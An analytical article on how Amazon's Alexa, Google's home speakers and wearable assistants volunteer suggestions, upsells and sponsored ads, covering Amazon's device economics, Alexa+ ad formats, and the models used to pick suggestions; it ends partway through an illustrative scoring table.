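# Sponsored suggestions and upselling by proactive smart speakers and wearable assistants

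## What assistants say unasked, and whose interest it serves

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant carry out spoken requests, mostly for small jobs such as playing music or setting timers. Some also make suggestions that the user didn't ask for. When a cook asks for a ten-minute timer, for example, Alexa might confirm it and then add a sentence that begins "by the way" and offers another feature or service. In Tom's Guide's *By the way, did you know Alexa's annoying suggestions can be turned off?*, the editor Alex Wawro describes hearing these suggestions after asking about the weather, a parcel or the meaning of a word. Wawro found them harmless at first, even cute, but was soon shouting at the speaker.

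Amazon decides what Alexa says unasked. Amazon also runs a shop, a music service and an advertising business, so a remark that sounds helpful may also be a sales pitch, and the listener has little to help them tell whether it is.

A proactive suggestion is anything an assistant says or shows that the user did not ask for. Engineers often use a narrower definition. *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (Miksik, Munasinghe and colleagues, 2020) contrasts proactive devices, which start the exchange themselves, with ordinary reactive ones, which wait for a keyword such as "Alexa", send the request that follows to the company's servers, reply or carry out the command, and go back to waiting. Its definition excludes the "one more thing" that some devices add to an answer, such as a traffic update after a request for directions. That makes sense for an engineer, since a device that speaks first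 must work out whether anyone is in the room and free to listen. The difference matters less to a potential buyer, because in both cases someone else chose the topic.

Smart speakers and wearables run what the industry calls ambient assistants, which are always available in the user's surroundings without the user having to pick up a phone or open an app. Amazon's Rohit Prasad, who led the science behind Alexa, told Fortune (2022) that such an assistant should anticipate needs, for example by telling someone in the kitchen that the bedroom light is still on.

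### Speakers, displays and wearables

A smart speaker makes unprompted suggestions by sound, while a smart display, which often has a camera, can also show them silently all day. Amazon sells both, and the five home products that Amazon (2026) announced in October include the Echo Dot and Echo Studio speakers, a 16-inch Echo Show display and a bedside clock. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, owners of Echo displays with cameras can register their faces, and the device may bring up reminders and news stories when it detects a registered face. Wearable assistants travel with their owners, and Amazon's smart glasses and Echo Buds earphones can read aloud phone notifications from apps and contacts that the wearer selects. This is only mildly proactive, since the wearer has chosen the senders. Much less is publicly documented about selling through wearables than through speakers.

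A reader can skip a banner on a web page, but a listener has to wait for a spoken aside to end or talk over it. Miksik and colleagues make a similar comparison with phone notifications, which people can glance at, leave for later or switch off. A smart speaker can't leave spoken announcements for its owner to check later, so its software has to pick the moment, and the researchers think one badly timed announcement is enough to make someone angry. Everyone in the room can also hear what it says, which matters when the message is private.

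For *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers*, Long and Chilton (2023) interviewed 15 Alexa users for an hour each, and 11 reported frustration with even simple tasks. Participants complained of long answers and misheard commands, and three called follow-up questions or hints useless and burdensome. The extra speech might last only a second or two, but it distracted people from what they were doing, and many had wanted a hands-free device so they could stay focused on other tasks. Long and Chilton recruited through a college email network, and the participants who gave their age averaged 26, so the interviews help explain the irritation but are weaker evidence of how common it is.

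The same study describes suggestions on Alexa's screens as less obtrusive than spoken ones. That may be true only when the screen shows them sparingly. The review *Amazon’s giant ads have ruined the Echo Show* calls the display's ads more intrusive than spoken asides, because the ads are almost always there, while the asides come only after someone has used the device.

### Who asked, and who gains

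How to judge a suggestion depends mostly on what the user had asked for and who profits from the choice of what to suggest. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The user alone gains | The platform gains | A paying third party gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The user asked for nothing** | A reminder that the bedroom light is on | A full-screen promotion of Amazon's own services on an Echo Show | A sponsored advertisement on the same screen |
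| **The user asked for something else** | After today's weather, an offer of the next few days' forecast | After the weather in Philadelphia, an offer of toys | After an order for paper towels, an advertisement for a cleaning product |
| **The user asked for a recommendation** | Restaurants that match a known taste for Thai food | Podcasts on Amazon Music, in reply to a question about music trends | A blender whose maker paid for first place |

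The blender example is invented, but the others come from published accounts. Gear Patrol's *How to Stop Alexa from Asking Annoying Follow-Up Questions* gives the longer forecast as an example. This aside is about as harmless as an aside can be, but the article still explains how to stop it.

In *Alexa, stop spamming me. Hey Google, you too*, Higginbotham (2021) heard from a man who had asked Alexa for the weather in Philadelphia before visiting his new granddaughter there. After the forecast, Alexa offered him a chance to buy some toys. This was an upsell, which is a suggestion that the user buy or subscribe to more, usually from the company that runs the assistant. A sponsored suggestion appears, or appears more prominently, because a third party paid for it. Higginbotham's account doesn't establish whether a toy maker had paid for this suggestion, and the man had no obvious way to find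 out.

According to Amazon's FAQ, someone who orders paper towels through Alexa or asks it for recipe ideas might later see or hear advertisements for cleaning products or cooking utensils. Alexa may also remember a preference, such as one for Thai restaurants, and use it when the user wants somewhere to eat. Such a suggestion serves the user's interest alone only if no restaurant pays to be included.

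Recommendations that a user requests are not strictly proactive, but they belong in the table because money can shape them in the same way and because the user may have barely asked. In Futurism's *Echo Chamber*, a podcast host named Newton recounts asking Alexa+, the newest version of Alexa, what it could do. It offered to help explore the music trends of Generation Z. Newton accepted, expecting information or songs, but was pointed to podcasts on Amazon Music, which belongs to the same company as Alexa+.

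Some suggestions can serve both the user and the company. A notice that a doorbell battery is running low helps the householder, and if it came with an offer to order batteries, it would also help Amazon. Tips about new features are even harder to classify. They cost nothing and may be welcome, but Amazon benefits when people use Alexa more, even if they don't buy anything.

### When helpful advice still carries a conflict of interest

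A conflict of interest exists when the party choosing what to recommend gains from a choice that may not be best for the user. It depends on that party's position, so it exists whether or not it ever harms the user.

Suppose Alexa can add one remark after the cook's timer. Amazon could have it mention that timers can have names, which helps the cook a little and earns Amazon nothing, or offer a music subscription, which earns Amazon money if the cook accepts. The subscription offer is the better remark for a cook who has been wanting music, but otherwise the tip is better. Amazon has the same conflict of interest in both cases, because it has a financial incentive to offer the subscription.

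A customer's satisfaction or annoyance doesn't prove whether there is a conflict of interest. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) summarises research on proactive assistants, which finds that how welcome an interruption is depends on its timing and usefulness, what people are doing, who is with them, and how much initiative they generally like from a device. An unsponsored weather tip can therefore be unwelcome, and an upsell welcome. Better timing might well make an upsell more effective, but it would not remove the seller's stake in it.

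Amazon's rules for outside developers are an attempt to reconcile selling with helping. These developers write "skills", the voice equivalent of apps, and a skill may recommend products from Amazon's shop. Amazon's *Design the Product Recommendation* tells developers to finish what the customer asked for first, so a yoga skill completes the session before it mentions a mat. They should pick relevant products that they love or have researched thoroughly. If the customer says no, they should wait before recommending again, perhaps for a day, and wait longer after a second refusal. The guide also advises a "soft sell", and its model opening begins with "By the way".

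In the worked example, a player is one level from the end of a trivia game when the skill brings up the developer's new board game, states that it earns from qualifying purchases, and asks whether the player would like to learn how to buy the game on Amazon. Someone who has nearly finished the trivia game may well enjoy the boxed version, but the developer and Amazon both gain if the player buys it. Amazon pays the developer a commission and no one has paid for the placement, so this is a conflict of interest but not a sponsored suggestion. The rules also confine recommendations to products available on Amazon's retail site, so even a well-meaning developer's skill cannot recommend the best board game for this player if it is sold only elsewhere.

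### How "by the way" became a habit

Soon after Amazon released the first Echo in 2014, Alexa had thousands of skills, but few people knew their names, so Amazon began recommending them aloud. In a post for developers from about 2018, Amazon's Paul Cutsinger explained that when customers finished with one skill, Alexa might suggest another. It would say "Because you used" the first skill, "Amazon recommends" the second, and ask whether they wanted to try it. Cutsinger compared this to the list on Amazon's product pages of what other buyers also bought. Amazon was experimenting with which skills to recommend and how often. Cutsinger wrote that a lot of people were discovering new skills this way, but he gave no figure and did not say how many found the question unwelcome.

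By early 2021 the asides had spread well beyond skills. Higginbotham, who writes about connected devices, heard three or four within a few days from Amazon and Google speakers, introduced by "by the way" or "as a side note". Most suggested ways to get more out of the product, but one asked for a rating of something Higginbotham had bought. Users complained about the asides in a Reddit thread, and MediaPost's *When Alexa And Google Offer Unsolicited Advice* quotes a user who described a "constant barrage" of offers after requests as plain as setting an alarm. Higginbotham did find Alexa's "hunches" helpful, such as a suggestion to turn off the porch light when the household seems to be going to bed, and had deliberately switched them on. But people think of these speakers as tools to command, and Higginbotham objected to them starting conversations, especially given both companies' history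 of using data to sell.

Google declined to answer Higginbotham's questions on the record. Amazon's spokesman, Jonathan Richardson, defended the prompts as a way to discover features. He wrote that web pages and apps can nest their options in menus, whereas voice has "an infinitely horizontal menu", and that it is difficult to educate people without overwhelming them. Asked how often a customer should expect a prompt, Amazon said only that it varies with the customer's engagement, settings and number of devices.

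The difficulty Richardson described is real. Nine of Long and Chilton's 15 interviewees struggled to find out what Alexa could do, and several knew that useful skills existed but used only the basics. Yet users in the same study strongly disliked hearing suggestions after a command, partly because the suggestions were often unrelated to it. The difficulty of discovering features explains why Alexa would give tips about unfamiliar ones, but not why it would offer toys.

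In December 2021, Bloomberg reported on internal Amazon documents from 2018 to 2021 that revealed a commercial reason for wanting people to discover more features. Business Insider's *Amazon is reportedly spending billions of dollars to try to keep people* (2021) reports that in some years, 15% to 25% of new users were no longer active in their second week. According to a planning document for 2019, new users found half the features they would ever use within three hours of switching the device on. Voicebot's *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest as Smart Speaker Sales Slow* notes that Amazon had long sold the devices at a loss in the hope of earning through its other services. Those earnings depend on people continuing to use the devices. According to Voicebot, the remedies Amazon was testing included suggesting things to try whenever a user talked to Alexa.

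Amazon said the documents were outdated or inaccurate, according to Tom's Guide's *People quickly grow tired of Alexa, report claims*. It told Business Insider that the three-hour finding rested on research from 2016 and no longer held. It added that the vast majority of customers were still active a month after registering a device, and that usage was growing. These statements conflict with the documents less than they seem to, because if 15% to 25% of new users had dropped out by the second week, 75% to 85% had not, and a company could fairly call that a vast majority. Amazon published no retention figure that would settle the matter. Even by its own account, it had reason to worry about the customers who left, and a prompt after every timer is an easy way to try to keep them.

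Alexa's unrequested remarks have continued after the controversy over them ended. Amazon has since added a spoken command that turns them off and has released Alexa+, but *Common problems with Amazon Alexa and how to fix them* (McClure, 2026) still lists talking too much among the assistant's usual faults. *3 Reasons To Ditch Your Amazon Alexa Device* (Oliveto, 2026) cites constant advertisements as one reason some owners are giving up their devices.

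## How the seller earns from what the assistant volunteers

Amazon planned to sell Echo speakers cheaply and earn the money back through its other services, much as a company might sell a cheap razor and profit from the blades. A 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents and interviews, reprinted by Kanebridge News as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, reported that Amazon generally sold Echo devices at or below the cost of making them and sometimes gave speakers away in promotions. Dave Limp, who then ran the devices division, told the Journal in 2019 that Amazon made its money when people used a device, not when they bought it.

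Owners mostly used their speakers for things that earn Amazon nothing, such as alarms and weather forecasts. A former senior employee recalled the worry that Amazon had hired 10,000 people and built "a smart timer". Between 2017 and 2021, Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion. That figure covers the whole division, including profitable products such as the Kindle e-reader and expensive projects such as a household robot. The Echo's share of the loss isn't public.

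### Downstream impact

The losses went on for years partly because Amazon judged its devices by "downstream impact", an internal estimate of what customers spend elsewhere at Amazon after getting a product or service. A team of economists developed it in 2011. The measure makes sense when one purchase clearly leads to another. Someone who buys a Kindle will very probably buy e-books for it, and the Kindle team helped bring about those sales even though the books division records them.

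The link was much weaker for the Echo. The devices team claimed part of the revenue from Amazon Music and, because people can order goods by voice, part of Amazon's shopping revenue. Former employees of the Alexa shopping team said that voice orders didn't bring in meaningful revenue. An Amazon spokeswoman said that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but declined to say how often or how much they bought. The estimate was also a range, and some of the newspaper's sources said the devices team quoted the top of it when pitching to senior managers.

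Two teams could also count the same money. Suppose a customer buys an Echo and a Fire TV streaming stick and then joins Prime, Amazon's paid membership. The Echo team and the Fire TV team could each claim part of the Prime fee. Using invented figures, if the customer paid $100 and each team claimed $60, the two devices would get credit for $120 of revenue. Each claim might look reasonable by itself, because either device could have persuaded the customer to join, so the error would show only when someone added the claims together.

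Andy Jassy, who became Amazon's chief executive in 2021, reviewed the profitability of its businesses and often asked their leaders to show how they would make money without counting downstream impact. He told the team behind Amazon Glow, a video-calling device, to make it profitable on the same terms. Glow lost money on each sale and didn't earn it back when customers used it, so Amazon dropped it in October 2022, about a year after launch.

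Jassy's demand changed the Echo team's incentives. While the estimate counted, a speaker that never tried to sell anything could still look valuable, because its owner might be spending more at Amazon anyway. Without the estimate, the speaker has to bring in money itself. The obvious ways to do that are to charge for Alexa and to sell advertising on it, and Amazon has since done both. The spokeswoman said the company would still measure its businesses partly by how they help others grow, so the older reasoning has not disappeared. Under either method, the device looks better when a user sets a timer and then accepts an offer of a music subscription.

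### How much advertising owners will put up with

Amazon had tried advertising through the speakers before. According to the Journal's investigation, the advertisements bothered users, so the company limited them. Annoying customers was risky for Amazon because an owner who unplugs a speaker also stops using Amazon's other services through it, and Amazon was already losing many new users early on. But that risk gives Amazon no reason to hold back a paid suggestion that people don't mind or don't recognise as paid.

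Amazon has been bolder with advertising on devices that have screens. Amazon Ads' *Reach and engage with customers through Echo Show devices* (2022) describes full-screen advertisements on the Echo Show's home screen, in rotation with recipes, news and weather. They are the plainest form of sponsored suggestion, since they appear without any request from the user. At first only entertainment companies could buy them, in the United States, Britain and Germany, and users could tap the screen or speak to watch a trailer. Under the current specification, Amazon Ads' *Alexa Home Screen*, an advertisement fills the screen when the user is more than four feet away and shrinks to one card in a grid when the user comes closer.

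Amazon Ads' *Managed Service Display Ads (US, UK, DE)* (2025) records that Amazon extended the advertisements to the Alexa+ home screen in July 2025. Owners complained that autumn. Tom's Guide's *Obnoxious full-screen ads are making the Amazon Echo Show useless* (2025) notes that the displays had previously advertised mostly through shopping lists and "by the way" remarks, but now showed full-screen advertisements between owners' own photographs. Engadget's *Don’t buy an Echo Show (you can have mine)* describes an advertisement for drill bits replacing a picture of the forest near the writer's old house.

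In Ars Technica's *People regret buying Amazon smart displays after being bombarded with ads*, Amazon's spokesperson replied that advertising was a small part of the experience and helped customers discover things they might like. Owners can swipe an ad away and opt out of interest-based ads, but according to Amazon's *Manage Ads and Other Suggested Content on Your Echo Devices*, they cannot turn off home-screen ads. Amazon kept developing the business despite the complaints. Amazon Ads' *Access premium Alexa inventory through Private Auction deals* (2026) announced in February that advertisers in ten countries could bid for home-screen space before it went to open auction.

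Customers have not restrained Amazon, but regulators may. In July 2026 the British government began consulting on whether to regulate Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant as services people use to choose radio stations. According to PPC Land's *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (2026), regulation would stop the companies from inserting most advertising before or during the live broadcasts they have to carry. It would not restrict what an assistant recommends.

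### Paid suggestions inside the answer

Alexa+ gave Amazon somewhere new to put advertising. People hold longer conversations with it than with the older Alexa, which mostly handled single commands, and they say more about what they want. On a call with investors on 31 July 2025, an analyst asked Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, how this might affect the company's finances. Jassy expected people to buy more devices and do more shopping, and thought that in time advertising could help them discover things and serve "as a lever to drive revenue" (Investing.com, *Earnings call transcript*, 2025). He could also imagine a further subscription charge. Alexa+ was then free for Prime members and cost everyone else $19.99 a month.

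The first format arrived about two weeks later. The table lists the main formats in Alexa+ and in Alexa for Shopping, the related assistant in Amazon's shop, as Amazon's announcements describe them.

| Format | What triggers it | Who pays Amazon | How a purchase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsored Products in Alexa+** (August 2025) | A question about products | Sellers and suppliers in Amazon's shop | The user tells Alexa to add the item to the cart |
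| **Conversational Entertainment Ads** (October 2025, extended in April and June 2026) | A question about what to watch | Streaming channels and companies that sell or rent films | The user subscribes, buys or rents on the device |
| **Sponsored prompts in Alexa for Shopping** (on sale by June 2026) | Browsing search results or a product page | Brands and sellers in Amazon's shop | The shopper buys from Amazon after a conversation |
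| **Agentic Ads** (June 2026) | A related request, or apparently a liking for a musician | Restaurants, concert performers and other outside businesses | Alexa places the order itself |

Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025) reports that Amazon has extended Sponsored Products, the paid listings in its search results, to conversations on Echo Show devices in the United States. A user who asks for recommendations gets both sponsored products and "organic" ones, which nobody has paid to include. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), published in June, gives the example of someone who asks to see mirrorless cameras. One of the cameras shown is sponsored, and the user can ask Alexa more about it or have it put in the cart. By then Amazon called the format Conversational Ads and offered it in audio as well as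 still images, so Alexa can speak the paid suggestion. Amazon says it matches these ads to what the customer has just asked and to its records of shopping, browsing and purchases.

Conversational Entertainment Ads work in much the same way for films and television. When a user says "show me comedy movies", the Echo Show displays ordinary results beside one sponsored tile. At first, the tile came only from companies that sell their streaming channels through Amazon's Prime Video (Amazon Ads, *Alexa+ tests entertainment content discovery through conversational AI*, 2025). Amazon added films to buy or rent in April 2026 (Amazon Ads, *Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+*, 2026), and in June it let advertisers book the tiles themselves rather than through its sales staff (Amazon Ads, *Self Service Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+*, 2026). PPC Land points out that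 the format responds only to questions about entertainment, so setting a timer doesn't bring up an ad. By August, Amazon had not said whether it would bring these ads to Alexa+ on Fire TV, where customers now pick the assistant's top recommendation over 40% more often than they did with the old Alexa.

Advertisers often appear on Alexa without choosing to. Amazon enrols existing Sponsored Products campaigns automatically, and in April it included Alexa in all new Prime Video campaigns of the relevant kind. A camera maker that expected its ads to appear on a web page may therefore have its product suggested during a conversation in someone's kitchen. Automatic enrolment gives Amazon many paid suggestions from the first day and spares advertisers extra work. As a result, many advertisers have probably given little thought to how a paid suggestion comes across in a conversation at home.

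### From dinner ideas to a delivered pizza

Amazon went further on 23 June 2026, the first day of its Prime Day sale, when it launched Agentic Ads, which let customers complete a purchase within the ad by talking to the assistant. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) names the first advertisers as the pizza chain Papa Johns and the musicians Beck, Jill Scott and Omar Courtz. The ads first ran only on Echo Show devices.

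In Amazon's pizza example, a user asks Alexa for dinner ideas on a Friday night. An advertisement for Papa Johns appears on the screen, and the user starts an order. Alexa uses past conversations to identify the user's favourite toppings, then asks whether they would like a large pepperoni pizza for a relaxing night in. If the user says yes, Alexa places the order for delivery within the same conversation.

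The user had asked only for dinner ideas, and a recipe or any nearby restaurant could have answered that. Alexa suggested Papa Johns because it was advertising. The suggestion would be convenient for someone who already wanted a Papa Johns pizza. Amazon doesn't mention whether Alexa would also suggest dinners that nobody had paid to promote, or whether it would compare the price with another pizzeria's without being asked.

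The remembered toppings make the paid offer more tempting. Alexa uses them here to personalise one advertiser's offer, though the user may have mentioned them for another reason, and Alexa could have used the same memory to find the best pepperoni pizza in the neighbourhood. Amazon explains the choice of toppings but not the choice of size, and a large pizza generally costs more than a small one.

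Amazon's announcement leaves out how Papa Johns pays, which affects how strong the conflict of interest is. If the chain pays each time the advertisement appears, Amazon earns money whether or not the user orders. If it pays a share of each order, Amazon has a financial interest in the user ordering, and in the order being larger.

In the concert example, the user requests even less. Someone who constantly asks Alexa for music by Beck, Scott or Courtz might see an advertisement for that artist's show. They can then ask about the concert, check prices and available seats, and book tickets, which go to their Ticketmaster account. A fan might be delighted to hear about the show, and it is hard to object that the suggestion is irrelevant, but the user asked only for a song.

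Charlotte Maines, the Amazon vice-president responsible for Alexa content and advertising, said the new ads "close the gap between intent and action". Shoppers lose time in that gap filling in forms and moving between apps, but they also use it to compare prices and reconsider the purchase.

### Alexa for Shopping and its sponsored prompts

In May 2026 Amazon merged Alexa+ with Rufus, the assistant in its shopping app, to make Alexa for Shopping, which works in the app, on the website and on Echo Show displays. Amazon says that what people tell Alexa at home informs what they see in the shop, and that Alexa at home also draws on what they browse and buy. In one of Amazon's examples, a parent discusses a child's science project with an Echo and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day the shopping app can recommend the supplies without the parent having to explain the project again. According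 to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), the service relies heavily on Amazon keeping people's shopping and conversation history.

Some of what the assistant volunteers is clearly useful. A user who finds a laptop too expensive can set a price alert, and the Echo announces when the price has fallen to the target. Amazon earns money if the user buys the laptop, but the user picked the laptop and the price. The user can also turn on Auto-Buy, which makes the purchase automatically once a product reaches the chosen price.

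Brands pay for sponsored prompts, which appear among search results or on product pages. A shopper who taps one starts a chat with Alexa for Shopping about the product or brand. Amazon describes the prompts as acting like "a virtual product expert". Customers in a shop can usually guess that an expert standing beside one brand's display works for that brand, but Alexa for Shopping both answers shoppers' ordinary questions and conducts the conversations that brands pay to start. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Drives Conversations Through AI Ads Across Open Web* (2026), Amazon began putting these prompts in display advertisements on other companies' websites in June.

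Amazon reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with one of these prompts continue the conversation about that brand. It also reports that adding prompts to a Sponsored Brands advertisement, which promotes a brand rather than a single item, raises conversions (generally purchases) by 6%. An advertisement that would have led 100 shoppers to buy would therefore lead about 106 to buy with a prompt added.

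Both figures suggest that prompts work for advertisers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether shoppers benefit. The 20% leaves out everyone who ignored the prompt, and more than four in five people who interacted with one didn't keep talking about the brand. Those who continued may have been interested, or may not have had a clear answer the first time. The six extra buyers are more important but just as hard to interpret. The conversion figure doesn't distinguish people who bought with good reason, perhaps after learning that a product would fit their kitchen, from people who passed over something cheaper or better or bought something they didn't need.

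Amazon could measure the benefit to shoppers more directly by reporting whether people who bought after a sponsored prompt returned the goods more often, how they rated them later, and what they paid compared with the price of similar products. The best test would compare these buyers with shoppers who asked the same questions and got answers with no paid content. The two published results also come from advertising on web pages and in an app, so they are weak evidence about paid suggestions that Alexa speaks aloud. PPC Land found no published performance figures for Conversational Entertainment Ads when Amazon extended the format in April.

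### Amazon's case for advertising

Amazon argues that advertising helps shoppers discover products and brands that suit them, and that conversation makes it more relevant. A person who tells Alexa they need a lamp for a child's room has given it the product, the setting and a hint of the style. Search Engine Land's *Amazon turns Alexa into a shopping agent — and an advertising platform* contrasts this with older online advertising, which has to infer what people want from their searches and clicks.

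Amazon lists hundreds of millions of products, and a good lamp from a new maker has few sales or reviews to raise it in the search results. Paying for placement may be the only way its maker can get it noticed. Advertisers also gain little from showing lamps to people who want cameras, so their interests match the user's up to a point.

When several products are relevant, the sponsored one may not be the best for the buyer. Ten lamps might all suit the child's room. The best-value lamp may earn its maker very little per sale, so the maker can't afford to bid much for advertising. The maker of a more expensive lamp with a bigger profit margin can bid more and take the sponsored place. Amazon could truthfully call that lamp relevant, and the parent might be happy with it, but the best-value lamp would still have been the better choice. The parent at least has a chance of finding that lamp on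 a screen that shows paid and unpaid results together.

Advertising helps pay for services that people get free or cheaply, and some users would happily accept occasional sponsored suggestions in exchange for a capable assistant. That is a reasonable bargain if users know they are making it. Echo Show owners who had their display before it showed full-screen advertisements might say that Amazon changed the terms after they had paid.

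Amazon has plenty of reason to continue. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside*, puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $78 billion a year, up from $2.95 billion in 2016. The total includes everything from search results to televised sport, so it doesn't measure what Alexa earns. If Alexa added 1% to that revenue, it would bring in $780 million a year, before costs. That would help, but it would not by itself cover losses as large as those of the devices business, which averaged more than $5 billion a year between 2017 and 2021.

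Agentic Ads appear to be the newest Alexa+ ad format as of early December 2026. *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos* (Shields, 2026) covers Amazon's yearly advertising conference in September, and the launches it describes are tools for buying and managing campaigns. It is less clear whether a company can pay for one of Alexa's "by the way" remarks. MediaPost's *Amazon Brings Voice Assistant To The Web, Expanding Ad Reach* lists "By The Way Voice Suggestions" among the advertising units for Alexa+, along with self-promotional ads. Amazon's own list of formats from June 2026 does not include the voice suggestions, so Amazon may keep them for its own products and features.

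### Google's home speakers

Google sells more advertising than Amazon, and both companies priced their smart speakers very low while competing for space in people's homes. When Google announced that Gemini for Home would replace Google Assistant on its speakers and displays, EMARKETER's *Google’s Gemini for Home takes aim at Alexa* predicted that the change would open new channels for voice advertising.

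There is no public sign so far that Google sells sponsored suggestions on these devices. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Google's second update of November 2026, which brought quicker responses to common commands, more expressive bedtime stories and fixes for follow-up questions, but no advertising. Google does upsell its own services. Mouse Print's *Google Home Speaker Upgrade Forces You Into a Trial Premium Plan* reports that people who set up the new assistant on an older speaker get a pitch for Google Home Premium, a paid subscription.

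Google has become more open to advertising in its Gemini chatbot app, which is separate from its speakers and which people mostly use in text. In December 2025 the company denied a report that advertisements were coming to the app, but the denial referred only to "current plans" (Tom's Guide, *Google denies report that ads are coming to Gemini*). By April its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, was "open-minded" about the idea (PhoneArena, 2026). He hinted that an advertising format that succeeded in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, could move to the Gemini app. Google has made no similar statement about its speakers.

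## How the assistant decides when to speak and what to suggest

After each answer, Alexa either stops or adds a suggestion. The fullest public description of how it chooses is Amazon Science's *Alexa gets better at predicting customers’ goals*, which in late 2020 introduced a feature that tries to infer a customer's "latent goal", meaning something the customer probably wants but hasn't asked for. The feature worked in English in the United States. In Amazon's example, someone asks how long to steep tea. Alexa answers that five minutes is a good place to start, then offers to set a five-minute timer.

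### From a question about tea to a timer

The process starts with a trigger model, a neural network that determines whether Alexa should volunteer a suggestion at all. It uses the text of the current session and whether the customer has accepted similar suggestions before. Amazon's early experiments showed why such a check was needed. When a customer asked for chicken recipes, one prototype followed up with, "Do you want me to play chicken sounds?"

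Amazon uses this failure to show that some conversations don't suit suggestions. But someone looking for a recipe might have welcomed an offer to put chicken on a shopping list, so the moment was reasonable even though the suggestion was absurd. A trigger model can prevent the absurd question by keeping Alexa quiet, but that also prevents the useful offer.

If the trigger model finds the moment suitable, a discovery model looks for the likely next goal. Among other things, it uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how common a request is in one context with how common it is overall. For a request y that follows a question x, the standard formula is:

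PMI(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ]

Here P(y) is the share of all requests that are y, and P(y | x) is the share among requests that come straight after x. Suppose, with invented figures, that timers make up 2% of all requests to Alexa but 30% of those that follow a question about steeping tea. The ratio is 15, so the PMI, its base-2 logarithm, is about 3.9. Suppose also that music makes up 35% of requests in both cases. Its ratio is 1 and its PMI is zero, because customers are just as likely to ask for music after a tea question as at any other time. The timer therefore scores higher than music, even though music is the most common request after a tea question.

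PMI is unreliable for rare requests. If one request in a million is for whale song, and one tea drinker in a thousand happens to ask for it next, the ratio is 1,000 and whale song ranks well above the timer. Amazon's model also uses other evidence, such as whether the customer was only rephrasing an earlier command and whether the two requests share a value, like the five minutes. Amazon improves the model over time by choosing the sample conversations it would learn most from.

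A high score means that many other customers went on to make the same request. An offer to set a timer saves one sentence for customers who would have asked anyway, but it helps more when someone would have forgotten their tea.

Alexa then has to pass the details to the next skill. One model picks out names and quantities from the conversation, including the five minutes from Alexa's own reply. Others convert them into a format the next skill can use, even if an outside developer wrote that skill and labels things differently. Amazon Science's 2021 article *Alexa enters the “age of self”* describes a customer who asks about the weather at a beach. To offer the driving time, Alexa has to turn the location in the weather request into the destination of a route. The article also describes planning a night out in a single conversation, from cinema tickets to restaurant and taxi bookings, so Alexa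 could use the same technique to lead a customer from a question to several purchases.

The last stage is bandit learning, which tries several options, measures the response and shows the better-performing ones more often. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler with a row of them must divide coins between testing machines and playing the best one found so far. Suppose Alexa can make three offers after a question about tea, and makes each one 1,000 times. Customers accept a timer 400 times, a guided meditation 60 times and a tea subscription 20 times. A system that counts acceptances will soon offer mostly timers, but one that counts revenue will offer mostly subscriptions if each subscription earns the company $30 and the other offers earn nothing.

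### What Amazon counts as success

Amazon says its bandit models track whether recommendations are "helping or not" and automatically suppress the ones that underperform, but it doesn't define "helping." The results it has published mostly measure use. *Latent Goal Discovery*, an Amazon page for skill developers, says the company expected participating skills to have 15% more conversations, and that some were seeing increases of over 200%. These figures are good for developers, but they don't count the customers who declined a suggestion or measure whether those who accepted were glad they did.

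Amazon's later figures have the same limitation. In an interview published by Amazon, Rohit Prasad, then the new head of the Alexa business, said that use of Alexa had grown by more than 30% in a year and gave proactive assistance as a key reason. Alexa was starting more than 30% of its smart-home actions. Prasad's examples of proactive assistance included routines, which owners set up themselves, so the smart-home figure may include lights that people had scheduled as well as lights that Alexa switched off on its own.

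Amazon has a way to detect dissatisfaction. The 2021 article describes a system that infers an error when a customer interrupts Alexa and rephrases the same request. The system was automatically correcting 15% of defects, but only those that enough people had run into. Cutting off a "by the way" remark is a similar signal, but Amazon hasn't said whether it counts these interruptions against the suggestion.

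The published description can't easily explain why Alexa offered the new grandfather toys after he asked about the weather in Philadelphia. The offer would have a high PMI score only if people who ask about Philadelphia's weather are unusually likely to ask for toys next. Alexa might have drawn on his shopping history, or Amazon might have been promoting toys to everyone that week. When Higginbotham asked about such remarks, Amazon's spokesman referred to undisclosed mechanisms for choosing the most relevant content.

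Even less is public about Alexa+. Amazon appears not to have published a similar step-by-step account of how it decides to make an unprompted suggestion. The 2020 design may no longer apply, because a generative model can compose a suggestion without choosing from a list of learned pairs. Amazon does report that Fire TV customers talk to Alexa+ nearly twice as much as they did to the original Alexa, and that they choose its top recommendation more often. PPC Land points out that Amazon gave no baseline, measurement period or method for either claim. People may talk to Alexa+ more because it is more useful or because they need more turns to get what they want, but either way Amazon has more opportunities to suggest something.

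### Adding revenue to the score

A simple scoring model shows how a commercial interest can change what an assistant says. It is an illustration and doesn't describe Amazon's actual software. For each possible suggestion, let p be the chance that the user accepts, v the value to a user who accepts, and c the cost of the interruption, which every listener bears. The expected benefit to the user is then:

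U = p·v − c

If the seller makes a margin of m on each acceptance, its expected revenue is R = p·m. The assistant makes the suggestion with the highest score, U + w·R, and stays silent if no score is above zero. The weight w is how much the company values a dollar of its own revenue compared with a dollar of benefit to the user. At w = 0, the score depends only on the benefit to the user.

Suppose a user who is cooking would pay five cents to avoid an interruption, and the assistant can remind them to set a timer, offer a music subscription or say nothing.

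| | p | v | m | U | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Say nothing** | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Timer reminder** | 0.5 | $0.40 | $0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| **Music subscription** | 0.02 | $1 | $30 | −0.03 | 0.60 | −0.03 + 0.60w |

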